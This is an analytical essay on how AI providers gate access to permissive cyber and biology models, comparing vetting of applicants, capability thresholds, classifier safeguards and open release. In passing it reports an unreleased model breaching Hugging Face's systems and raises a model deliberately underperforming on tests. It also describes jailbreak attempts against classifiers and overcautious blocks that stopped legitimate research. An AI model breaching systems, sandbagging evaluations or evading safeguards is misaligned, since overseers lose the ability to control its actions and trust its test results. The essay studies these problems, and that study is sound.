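- Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

The split exists because Anthropic knows nothing about a security company's customers, even if it has checked the company thoroughly. A product that passes those customers' prompts to a permissive version of the model would give them access without any check.

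### A small firm applies

A hypothetical penetration-testing firm, which clients pay to break into their networks, has six employees and no accreditation, and has been in business for four years.

The firm needs an Enterprise or API account, because customers on cheaper plans can get only Defense Access. One of its administrators applies through Anthropic's online portal, where they give the firm's registration details, verify their own identity and describe what the testers do.

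An established firm then needs only one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams), or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. So even a tiny firm could avoid the rest of the paperwork if it had recently been credited with finding one flaw.

Suppose this firm has no such credit. It must then provide all of the following:

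- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the last 12 months.

The firm can manage this, but a consultant who works alone couldn't, because there is no second certified tester, and a company founded last spring couldn't either. Both could still apply for Defense Access.

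The firm also has to attest that it uses phishing-resistant logins, accounts on the company's domain, and devices under its control, and that it replaces API keys regularly, limits outgoing network traffic, and runs background checks on staff. For a firm of six people, this could easily be more work than finding the documents.

Anthropic aims to review the firm's application in two weeks, although high demand has made reviews slower. In the meantime, the firm can use Defense Access if it already qualifies. If Anthropic turns it down for the higher tier, the firm can reapply after seven days with better evidence.

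If Anthropic approves the firm, the firm may use Claude to attack its own systems, but this is of limited use to a business that tests other people's systems. For client work, it must also register its testing as a managed service and explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It must name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. This review takes about a week. Even if Anthropic meets both targets, a firm that completes the steps one after the other will wait about three weeks before it can use the permissive version on a client's network.

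Finally, an administrator has to switch the access on. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, they do this by attaching the approval to a workspace, a separate area within the firm's account, and adding the testers to it. Only members of the team named in the application may join. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, which is unlikely for a firm of six, its assigned workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit.

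By the end of the review, Anthropic has good reason to think that the firm is real, employs trained people and has recently done at least one genuine job. This is decent evidence about what the firm will do next. But the evidence listed for small firms doesn't include a future client's consent to a test, so the estimate is based mainly on who the firm is and what it has done before.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red

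In February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak. The two tiers of approval are Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents, and Daybreak Red, for advanced security assessments and controlled research into flaws. As at Anthropic, individuals can apply only for the lower tier.

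OpenAI weighs identity and trust checks, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion measures benefit, much like the one IAPS recommended, and has little to do with the applicant's honesty. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's security capabilities and planned defensive work but, unlike Anthropic, it doesn't list qualifying documents in its programme overview. A small firm would therefore find it harder to tell in advance whether it had enough evidence to qualify.

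The tiers also differ in which models they give access to. "Reduced refusals" in this table means the model still has safeguards but refuses less security work.

| Model | Without approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
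| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

A hospital's security team with Blue gets extra help from GPT-6 Sol, but only the same help as any other customer from GPT-6.2 Astra. So OpenAI takes capability into account even in a programme built around use. The decision rule also takes it into account, since a stronger model raises the possible harm.

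After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and it then has to be on for the request itself. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a switch for this that is off by default, and a program that uses the API has to include the right setting. An approved engineer who asks for help with a spreadsheet therefore gets the ordinary safeguards unless they have turned Daybreak on.

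This design is sensible because it limits how long the permissive behaviour is available and gives OpenAI a little information about the task when someone performs it. But the reliability of that information depends on the user's honesty, and someone who has stolen the account can flip the switch too.

OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal work and directs companies that serve customers to a separate partner programme. It also warns that a purchase or contract does not guarantee approval.

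### One exploit, three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the levels of access differ. It dates from May, before the Blue and Red tiers, when the choices were ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The example has two linked requests, and OpenAI compares two levels of access on each.

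The first request is for a proof of concept, meaning a working exploit, for a published flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses. Either the system flags the chat as a possible security risk and tells the user how to apply for Trusted Access, or the model offers something safer, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit, builds a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, and documents both.

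In the second request, the user asks the model to test the exploit on a live website by running a command that prints operating system details. The command does no damage, but anyone who can run it can probably run harmful ones too. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access now declines and offers to help find and patch affected systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a tool that attacks the given address, then reports that it tried the tool on a local test service, broke in and read the system details.

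Neither request claims permission. The system relies on the user's account instead, so the user doesn't have to argue with the model. This avoids the problem that Campbell and colleagues found with claims of permission typed into a chat. But the account shows only that OpenAI has approved the user for this kind of work, and nothing in the exchange shows who owns the website. OpenAI forbids unauthorised tests and says it pairs the permissive model with stronger verification and monitoring for misuse.

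OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5. It isn't much better at hacking, and OpenAI did not expect it to do better on every security test. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that model and the public Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and only vetted applicants can get Mythos. On one test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. An applicant who fails the check therefore loses very little for most purposes, but loses more if their work lies in the restricted areas.

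### Vetting biologists

A provider of biology models can tell less about intended use from the request itself. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic grew more concerned about the ambiguous chikungunya proposal after it found signs that the research was meant for a military research body.

OpenAI has set up several routes for biologists. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets vetted organisations use the company's mainline models for biological work after they describe themselves and their proposed uses. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, and they get the application from their account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved institutions get more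 detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks output associated with weapons.

OpenAI also limits access to GPT-Rosalind, a model it launched in April 2026 to help life scientists review evidence, form hypotheses and plan experiments. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists three conditions. The organisation must be working to improve human health, doing legitimate life-science research, and maintaining strong security and governance controls. The first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute, and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific.

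These customers are easy to recognise as legitimate, so estimating their use takes little work and doesn't show much about how OpenAI would handle a doubtful case. The first condition, read literally, would also exclude even a responsible laboratory that studies crop diseases.

At launch, OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind to enterprise customers in the United States, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery*. It has since added a plan for laboratories at American universities, with its own eligibility checks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, buying a subscription does not give access, and an organisation's approval determines which workspaces and products it can use.

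Anthropic started with a stricter policy, which restricted access by capability. In August 2026 it was still blocking professional biology and drug-development queries on its Fable models, so researchers in biology and chemistry had to use its less capable Opus models. In the same announcement, the company offered free and discounted subscriptions to people who could prove that they led an academic or nonprofit laboratory. A virology professor could therefore verify a university post and get a free Claude subscription, but still be blocked from using Fable for virology.

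By then, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists that it was developing with the US government. Researchers can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. The company says it gives access to vetted organisations for life-science research and development. Its announcements give less detail about the evidence required than the rules for cyber applicants do.

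### Matching the check to the tool

Many developers of specialised biological tools are university groups that, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, can't afford to employ reviewers, and they may not know whether their tool is dangerous. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) offers them a scheme for managing access. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, published it.

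The developer assigns the tool to one of four risk levels, according to how much it could help somebody design a pathogen or toxin. A tool gets a higher level if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. The level determines what the developer has to know about a user. Requirements are lower for API users than for people who download the whole model.

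| Risk level | Example | To download the model | To use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | No checks | No checks |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate user | No checks |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity | The same, plus a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate user |
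| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments on variants | The same, plus a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate user with a reason to use the tool |

To establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the developer can check an email address or phone number and confirm an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. If the user must also have a reason for access, the developer should verify their identity more thoroughly, perhaps with a video call or government ID, and look for a connection to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer should see plans, funding documents or evidence of institutional support, and can contact a colleague who knows about the work.

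For most tools, the developer asks only about the person and the institution. It asks for documents about the task only at the top level, where the extra effort is easiest to justify. OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications, by contrast, was mostly about the product.

API users face lighter checks because the host keeps control of the model. For downloaded copies at levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello want the licence to forbid passing the model on, though this would not stop people who are willing to break the licence.

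Companies that print DNA already go further, and for orders that resemble a pathogen or toxin they often ask for proof that the institution is legitimate and a signed approval from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello think checks on software can be a little more lenient, because a design on a screen still has to be made in a laboratory. Their framework is advice based on interviews and a workshop with experts, and it doesn't include data on how many malicious users each check would stop.

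Google DeepMind uses an older and simpler way to divide users of AlphaFold 3, its 2024 model for predicting protein structures. Anyone can use a version of the model through a hosted service, and people who demonstrate an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can also download the weights.

Like Meta's rule for LLaMA, AlphaFold 3's access rule counts as use-based gating, but it is a poor test for harmful intent because it excludes a drug company with an excellent safety record and admits a malicious postdoc. AlphaFold 3 also resembles the NTI example for the lowest risk level, where no check is necessary. The rule makes more sense as a way to protect commercial interests, although Carter and Butchello note that companies often consider security and misuse in such decisions as well.

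### Organisation, task and account security

The next table sorts the evidence in these schemes by what it is about.

| Scheme | The organisation or person | The task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber programme | ID, registration, accreditation, certified testers | Description of the work, past test report, internal or client use | Login security, API keys, control of devices |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Identity, security capabilities, value to wider cybersecurity | Intended defensive work, switch on each request | Login security |
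| OpenAI's life-science access | Legitimate research institution, biosafety controls | Proposed uses, health aims | Account and data security, existing service agreement |
| Anthropic's life-science programme | Vetted organisation | Life-science research and development | Data retention |
| NTI framework | Affiliation, ID, publications | Reason for access, project documents | Training in safeguarding the tool |
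| AlphaFold 3 weights | Academic or noncommercial affiliation | Noncommercial use, inferred from the affiliation | None |

Account security, the last column, matters a lot because it reduces diversion by keeping thieves out of approved accounts. From June 2026, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account protection, and let organisations attest to phishing-resistant logins instead. A criminal gang could meet this requirement at least as easily as a hospital, so meeting it is almost no evidence of what an applicant plans to do.

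Anthropic lists background checks on staff among the security controls, but they also provide some evidence, though weak, about the people who will use the model.

Evidence about the task is generally the weakest. A description of planned work is only a stated purpose, and a test report shows what the firm did last year. Project documents from a funder are better, because the funder has read the plan and has reason to care whether it is true. In security testing, the equivalent is the signed contract with the client. Anthropic accepts a redacted statement of work as proof of a firm's experience, but it could in principle ask for one before each new engagement. This would give a much better estimate of the task, but it would require a lot of paperwork and tell Anthropic who is about to be tested.

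### Results so far

The best-known figures come from Project Glasswing, which predates Anthropic's tiers and gave access mostly by selecting participants. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June it added about 150 organisations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too.

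Anthropic kept the group small because it had no safe way to expand it. *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges that neither Anthropic nor, as far as the company knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release such a model generally. Anthropic planned to give many more organisations similar capabilities for specific defensive tasks through the Cyber Verification Program.

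*Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by the time of the expansion. If the original 50 or so partners found nearly all of them, they averaged about 200 each in roughly two months. Organisations outside the programme also benefited. Large American banks shared findings with smaller banks that had no access, and Anthropic relaxed its rules so that partners could tell regulators, software maintainers and the public about flaws, provided they disclosed them responsibly.

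This is good evidence that access for well-chosen defenders is valuable, but weaker evidence for the restriction. The total counts flaws found, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Other tools would have found some of these flaws anyway. The total would also be the same if a partner had used the model to attack its competitors as well.

The closest thing to a result on misuse is Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covered eight months of abuse of its systems. The Indian Express notes that only one case involved a Fable or Mythos model, and that was a covert effort to copy a model's abilities. This is mildly encouraging, but the report includes only the misuse that Anthropic caught. Fable also has strict safeguards for everybody, so the lack of other cases may be due more to its classifiers than to any judgement about users.

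The group of approved organisations was also too small to reveal much. This holds even if we ignore the breach of Mythos Preview and assume that Anthropic would have noticed any misuse by its 200 Glasswing partners. If 1 in 100 such organisations were malicious, there would still be a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of seeing no misuse. At a rate of 1.5%, the chance would be about 5%. Yet if the added harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the decision rule requires a misuse rate below about 0.1%. Anthropic would need about 3,000 partners with no misuse to show that with 95% confidence.

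The partners' real misuse rate is probably far lower than 1%, given how carefully Anthropic chose them. But that estimate relies on what we know about companies like Microsoft and Nvidia, so it doesn't carry over to a programme that anyone with a photo ID can apply to. A provider also can't count the misuse it has prevented by turning people away, because it doesn't know what they would have done with the permissive version.

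## The case for deciding by capability

The case for deciding access by capability rests largely on the fact that a provider can test a model directly but has no such test for an applicant's intentions. Anthropic, for example, can find out what a model can do by giving it tasks before anyone outside the company has access. Showing that its applicants rarely misuse the model would take much longer and require thousands of well-behaved partners.

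### Testing the model instead of the applicant

In June 2026 Anthropic launched two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This is a difficult step in designing viruses that carry gene therapies, and the same skill could also help somebody design a dangerous virus. Dyno Therapeutics had developed the candidates used in the test and had not published them, so the model could hardly have memorised the answers. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, but the newest ones still beat AI systems built specifically for work on proteins.

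A provider can repeat a capability test on every new version of a model and let outsiders run their own. It has no comparable test for how an applicant will use the model. It can confirm that a virologist has a laboratory and a clean record, but the virologist may not have decided what to do next year, or may lie about it.

A rule based on a model's capability also treats applicants alike. A student and a famous professor get the same answers, neither has to send in a passport to prove who they are, and the provider can't favour prestigious institutions. However, a block on virology hinders virologists far more than anyone else.

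The argument is most convincing when a single misuse could kill a great many people. The tolerable misuse rate under the decision rule is then so low that no realistic check on applicants would be enough. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that purpose is especially hard to judge in biology because honest research can look dangerous. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. People with harmful aims can therefore present their work as ordinary research.

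Anthropic also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could supply a real institute with publications and a biosafety officer, so the most dangerous applicants may be the ones best able to pass a provider's checks.

Some harm doesn't involve a malicious user. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Vetting customers can't prevent this, because an unreleased model has no customers. Safeguards based on what the model can do, such as isolated test environments, at least address this risk.

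### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a predefined level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish their thresholds in safety frameworks. These frameworks began as voluntary policies, but laws in California and the European Union now refer to such documents.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the procedure in most detail. Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities each would require. Those abilities define a "critical capability level". In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI.

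Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations. It tries to give the model the extra software and computing power that real users might add, since a model on its own may do worse than a product built on it. It also sets an alert threshold meant to be triggered early enough to allow for improvements before the next full assessment.

If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response. The response usually includes safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use or verifying its users. Google then tests whether people can get around these safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. For a model at the critical level, Google also prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that this risk is acceptable. An internal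 body has to agree before Google releases the model to outside users.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* work on similar lines. The table gives the levels that matter most for misuse.

| Developer | Level of capability | What the developer plans or has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Run classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users; keep testing them; protect the weights |
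| Anthropic | Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses |
| OpenAI | High | Reduce the risk sufficiently before deployment |
| OpenAI | Critical | Reduce the risk sufficiently during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Tracked, for significant but not severe harm | Assess the remaining risk and get internal approval before outside release |
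| Google DeepMind | Critical, for severe harm | The same, plus a safety case and stronger security |

Anthropic has no cyber threshold in this policy and rates cyber risk under a separate compliance framework.

These definitions describe attackers as well as models. Anthropic's lower level refers to people with something like an undergraduate science degree, and its higher one to a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Google's level for biological and other mass-casualty weapons refers to attackers with low to medium resources. So whoever sets a threshold still has to guess who might misuse the model. But the guess is about attackers in general, so the developer doesn't have to repeat it for each applicant.

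### One model under two names

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it didn't have good enough safeguards. Less than three months later, it released a model of the same class to everybody. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Fable 5 has safeguard classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier detects a risky request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the system tells the user. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic therefore used capability to decide both that Fable needed classifiers and which model could safely answer in its place. If a classifier flags a harmless request by mistake, the user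 still gets an answer, though of somewhat lower quality.

Anthropic reported that these fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure covers all users, most of whom don't ask about viruses or exploits. Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic later said it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

In earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It was no longer sure this was enough, because its models had become better at real scientific tasks and it worried about well-funded groups seeking help with dangerous research. A broad block should also make decomposition attacks harder, since it catches many of the innocent-looking questions into which an attacker can split a dangerous request. Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back while it built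 a more precise classifier, but it estimated that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad block let it release the model sooner to people such as programmers and accountants, while mostly keeping it from biologists.

The cyber classifiers did well in tests. They kept Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's hacking tasks, although nobody was trying to evade them in those runs. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards), and it complied with none. Bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of request. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow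 and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

Anthropic gave the partners in Project Glasswing access to Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. It planned a separate programme to give biologists access with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards still on.

The safeguards also reduced privacy for everyone. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. In September it let eligible customers opt out until it could offer them a system that stores the data in their own cloud infrastructure.

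### How far Anthropic has narrowed the limits

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier. In Anthropic's tests, it reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to an older model by about 85%. If that figure is right, Anthropic now considered it safe for Fable 5 to answer most of the biology requests it used to pass on. These included questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Clinicians also got more help.

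The average improved greatly, but professional biologists, who had lost the most at launch, saw little change because Anthropic still had Fable 5 pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an Opus model.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code, its coding tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Some of the drop came from a rule change that let the public model look for vulnerabilities, so the 60% doesn't measure how much better the classifier had become at separating good requests from bad ones.

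Fable 5.1 still hands off requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs. In the earlier example, the hospital could now use the public model to look for flaws in its own source code, but the security firm would still need approval for most of its work.

Mythos 5.1 was more capable in research biology than Mythos 5 but did not reach the next threshold, so Anthropic kept the same safeguards in that area.

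The remaining restrictions measurably reduce performance even in programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its public safeguards on. Since they are the same model, the safeguards probably account for most of the gap.

### What models refuse in practice

Most of these figures come from Anthropic's own tests. For a wider comparison there is BioTIER, a benchmark by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts, which 15 experts with PhDs wrote by hand and sorted into three sets:

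- 249 prompts ask for the most dangerous information, which a model should refuse to give anybody.
- 149 concern dual-use research, where a model should refuse the general public but help verified researchers.
- 144 concern harmless biology, including topics close to the dangerous ones. A model should always answer these.

SecureBio tried the prompts on 52 models from ten developers. On the first two sets combined, refusal rates ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%. On the harmless set, almost every model answered almost every prompt, and the lowest answer rate was 75%.

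The more cautious models did refuse more harmless prompts, but mostly ones near the boundary. SecureBio concludes that developers could reduce this problem by defining the boundary better. Some evidence supports this. In about three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro increased its refusals of risky prompts by almost 30% without refusing more harmless ones. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 became more permissive, so users can't assume that a model's limits will stay the same.

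These results are encouraging for capability-based gating because they suggest a provider can block dangerous biology without blocking most biology, as Fable 5 did at launch. But the scoring leaves out the people use-based gating would help most. BioTIER tests what the public gets, so it counts a refusal on any of the 149 dual-use prompts as correct. Refusing a vaccine designer who needs one of those answers therefore doesn't count as an over-refusal. SecureBio also hasn't yet tested resistance to jailbreaks or the quality of the answers.

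Another weakness BioTIER points to is that a developer can restrict only its own models. No open-weight model refused even half of the risky prompts, and SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead in capability. Strict safeguards on a closed model do little good if an attacker can download a permissive model that is nearly as capable.

### Uncertain thresholds and incomplete tests

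Capability is easier to test than intention, but still hard to test. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

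OpenAI had not decided that Astra met this definition. It still paused any work on the model that lacked stricter security, and planned to ask governments and independent safety organisations to test it before deployment. Eight days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold, and the company was rewriting the framework. I think these precautions were a reasonable response to doubt, but they mean a capability rule can restrict people because of what a model might be able to do.

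The other two companies have similar difficulties. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". In its current policy, the company says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Google also expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis.

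Tests can also underestimate what a model can do with better tools and more effort. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Google warns that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company does in its risk assessments. A model might even recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which would mislead the assessor just as a false answer on an application form would.

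Outside reviewers have found the frameworks vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores cover written commitments, not what companies do, and they predate the current Anthropic and Google versions. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the 2026 update, still criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

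The thresholds are also less fixed than they look. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. It now separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry, and won't commit to following the recommendations if other companies don't. Google may judge a release less risky if a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. This is sound reasoning about marginal risk, but if every company reasons this way, standards could fall across the industry without anyone choosing that.

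### Capability first, then use

Providers often use the two rules in sequence. They test a model to decide whether to restrict some of its abilities, then assess applicants to decide who may use the restricted ones. Anthropic gave Fable 5 its classifiers because of what the model could do, and lifts some of them in Mythos 5 for people it has vetted.

In October 2024, Anthropic proposed adjusting safeguards for partners after assessing their trustworthiness and the benefits of their use. Under its current policy, the protections for a model that could help with weapons include exemptions for trusted users. Google lists user verification as a possible safeguard, and SecureBio's set of dual-use prompts is based on the assumption that a provider can tell verified researchers from everyone else.

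Assessing the model before the applicants saves a lot of work, because the provider then needs to vet only people whose work would be blocked by a restriction. If it started with the applicants, it would also have to investigate people who only wanted help with a spreadsheet.

Occasionally the choice of users affects how strictly Google has to judge a model, instead of the reverse. Google may skip the full capability assessment when it gives a model to a small number of trusted testers, provided its governance body accepts the risk. It also treats small private deployments as potentially much less risky than public ones.

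### Where the rules still conflict

When nobody is sure what a model can do, someone who decides by capability will want to restrict it for everyone until the tests are clearer. Someone who decides by use may instead want to give it to well-known defenders straight away, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so that they have time to prepare.

Use-based and capability-based rules also conflict over access to the most dangerous knowledge. SecureBio wants models to refuse its 249 highest-risk prompts for everyone, which would include a government laboratory working on countermeasures. Under a use-based rule, the provider would consider whether it knew that laboratory well enough to make an exception.

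*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* tries to combine the two rules by sorting AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1 contains limited models for learning, which anyone could download and use anonymously. Tier 2 contains models for research and development, whose users would have to register and pass identity checks that get stricter as capability rises. Tier 3 contains models at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations could use and nobody could freely download.

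An independent body would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). The system's tier is the highest of the four ratings:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose a company offers a model for schools. That purpose suggests Tier 1, but tests of dangerous capabilities suggest Tier 3. The model goes into Tier 3, because "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". Purpose matters again when an organisation applies to use the model. The autonomy rating also partly addresses the problem of tools, since a modest model can move up a tier once somebody builds it into an agent that acts for long periods without supervision.

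Taking the highest rating is simple and hard to game, but blunt. Fable 5 was among the most capable models available in June 2026 and could work alone for long periods, so it would almost certainly belong in Tier 3. The public would lose all access to it, even though more than 95% of sessions never triggered a fallback. Good safeguards wouldn't change this, because under the proposal a strong safety record widens access only within a tier.

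Anthropic's classifiers restrict a few subjects and leave the rest of the model open, which is much better for most users as long as the classifiers work. If the classifiers failed, a capability-based access tier would still keep unvetted users out. Neither arrangement helps once another developer publishes an equally capable model, and the proposal concedes that some will do so anyway.

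## The case for open release

Both kinds of gating depend on a provider being able to keep a capability away from people it hasn't approved. Supporters of open release doubt that providers can do this for long, and think the attempt burdens honest users too much. They want developers to publish model weights unless there is good evidence that publication would add serious harm.

### What users gain

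In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to reverse-engineer the OpenAI breach. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable had blocked this work because their safeguards misclassified it as an attempt to write an exploit. A verification programme might have helped eventually, but even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier is slow during a break-in.

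More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that July that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate the attacks. The companies accepted that open weights carry real risks but urged policymakers not to prohibit them. Some signatories have money at stake, including Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models. Anthropic, which didn't sign, also has money at stake because it sells access to closed models.

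Open weights also help researchers, who can study the model's internal workings, repeat an experiment on the same version years later, and publish results that embarrass the developer without worrying about losing access. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that open models let more people decide what a model should and shouldn't do, instead of leaving this to a few companies.

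Open models can also protect privacy, which is why a hospital might want to run one on its own machines. They can be cheaper too, because many firms can host the same model and compete for customers. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that Revolut, a European online bank, moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these cheaper models over the next year.

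Most of these benefits don't depend on having the latest model. Revolut saved money with models somewhat behind the best closed ones, and a researcher can learn a lot from last year's weights. The exception is defence against attackers who already have something better. The benefits are therefore a good argument for publishing models eventually, but a weaker one for publishing them as soon as they are finished.

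### Marginal risk as a test

Kapoor and colleagues think an open model should be judged by what it adds to the tools people already have, after counting the defences that already work against those tools. Critics of open release often point out that a model can help somebody write a phishing email or find a software flaw, but Kapoor and colleagues respond that criminals did both before language models existed. A better-written phishing email, for example, does little extra harm if the mail filter still catches it.

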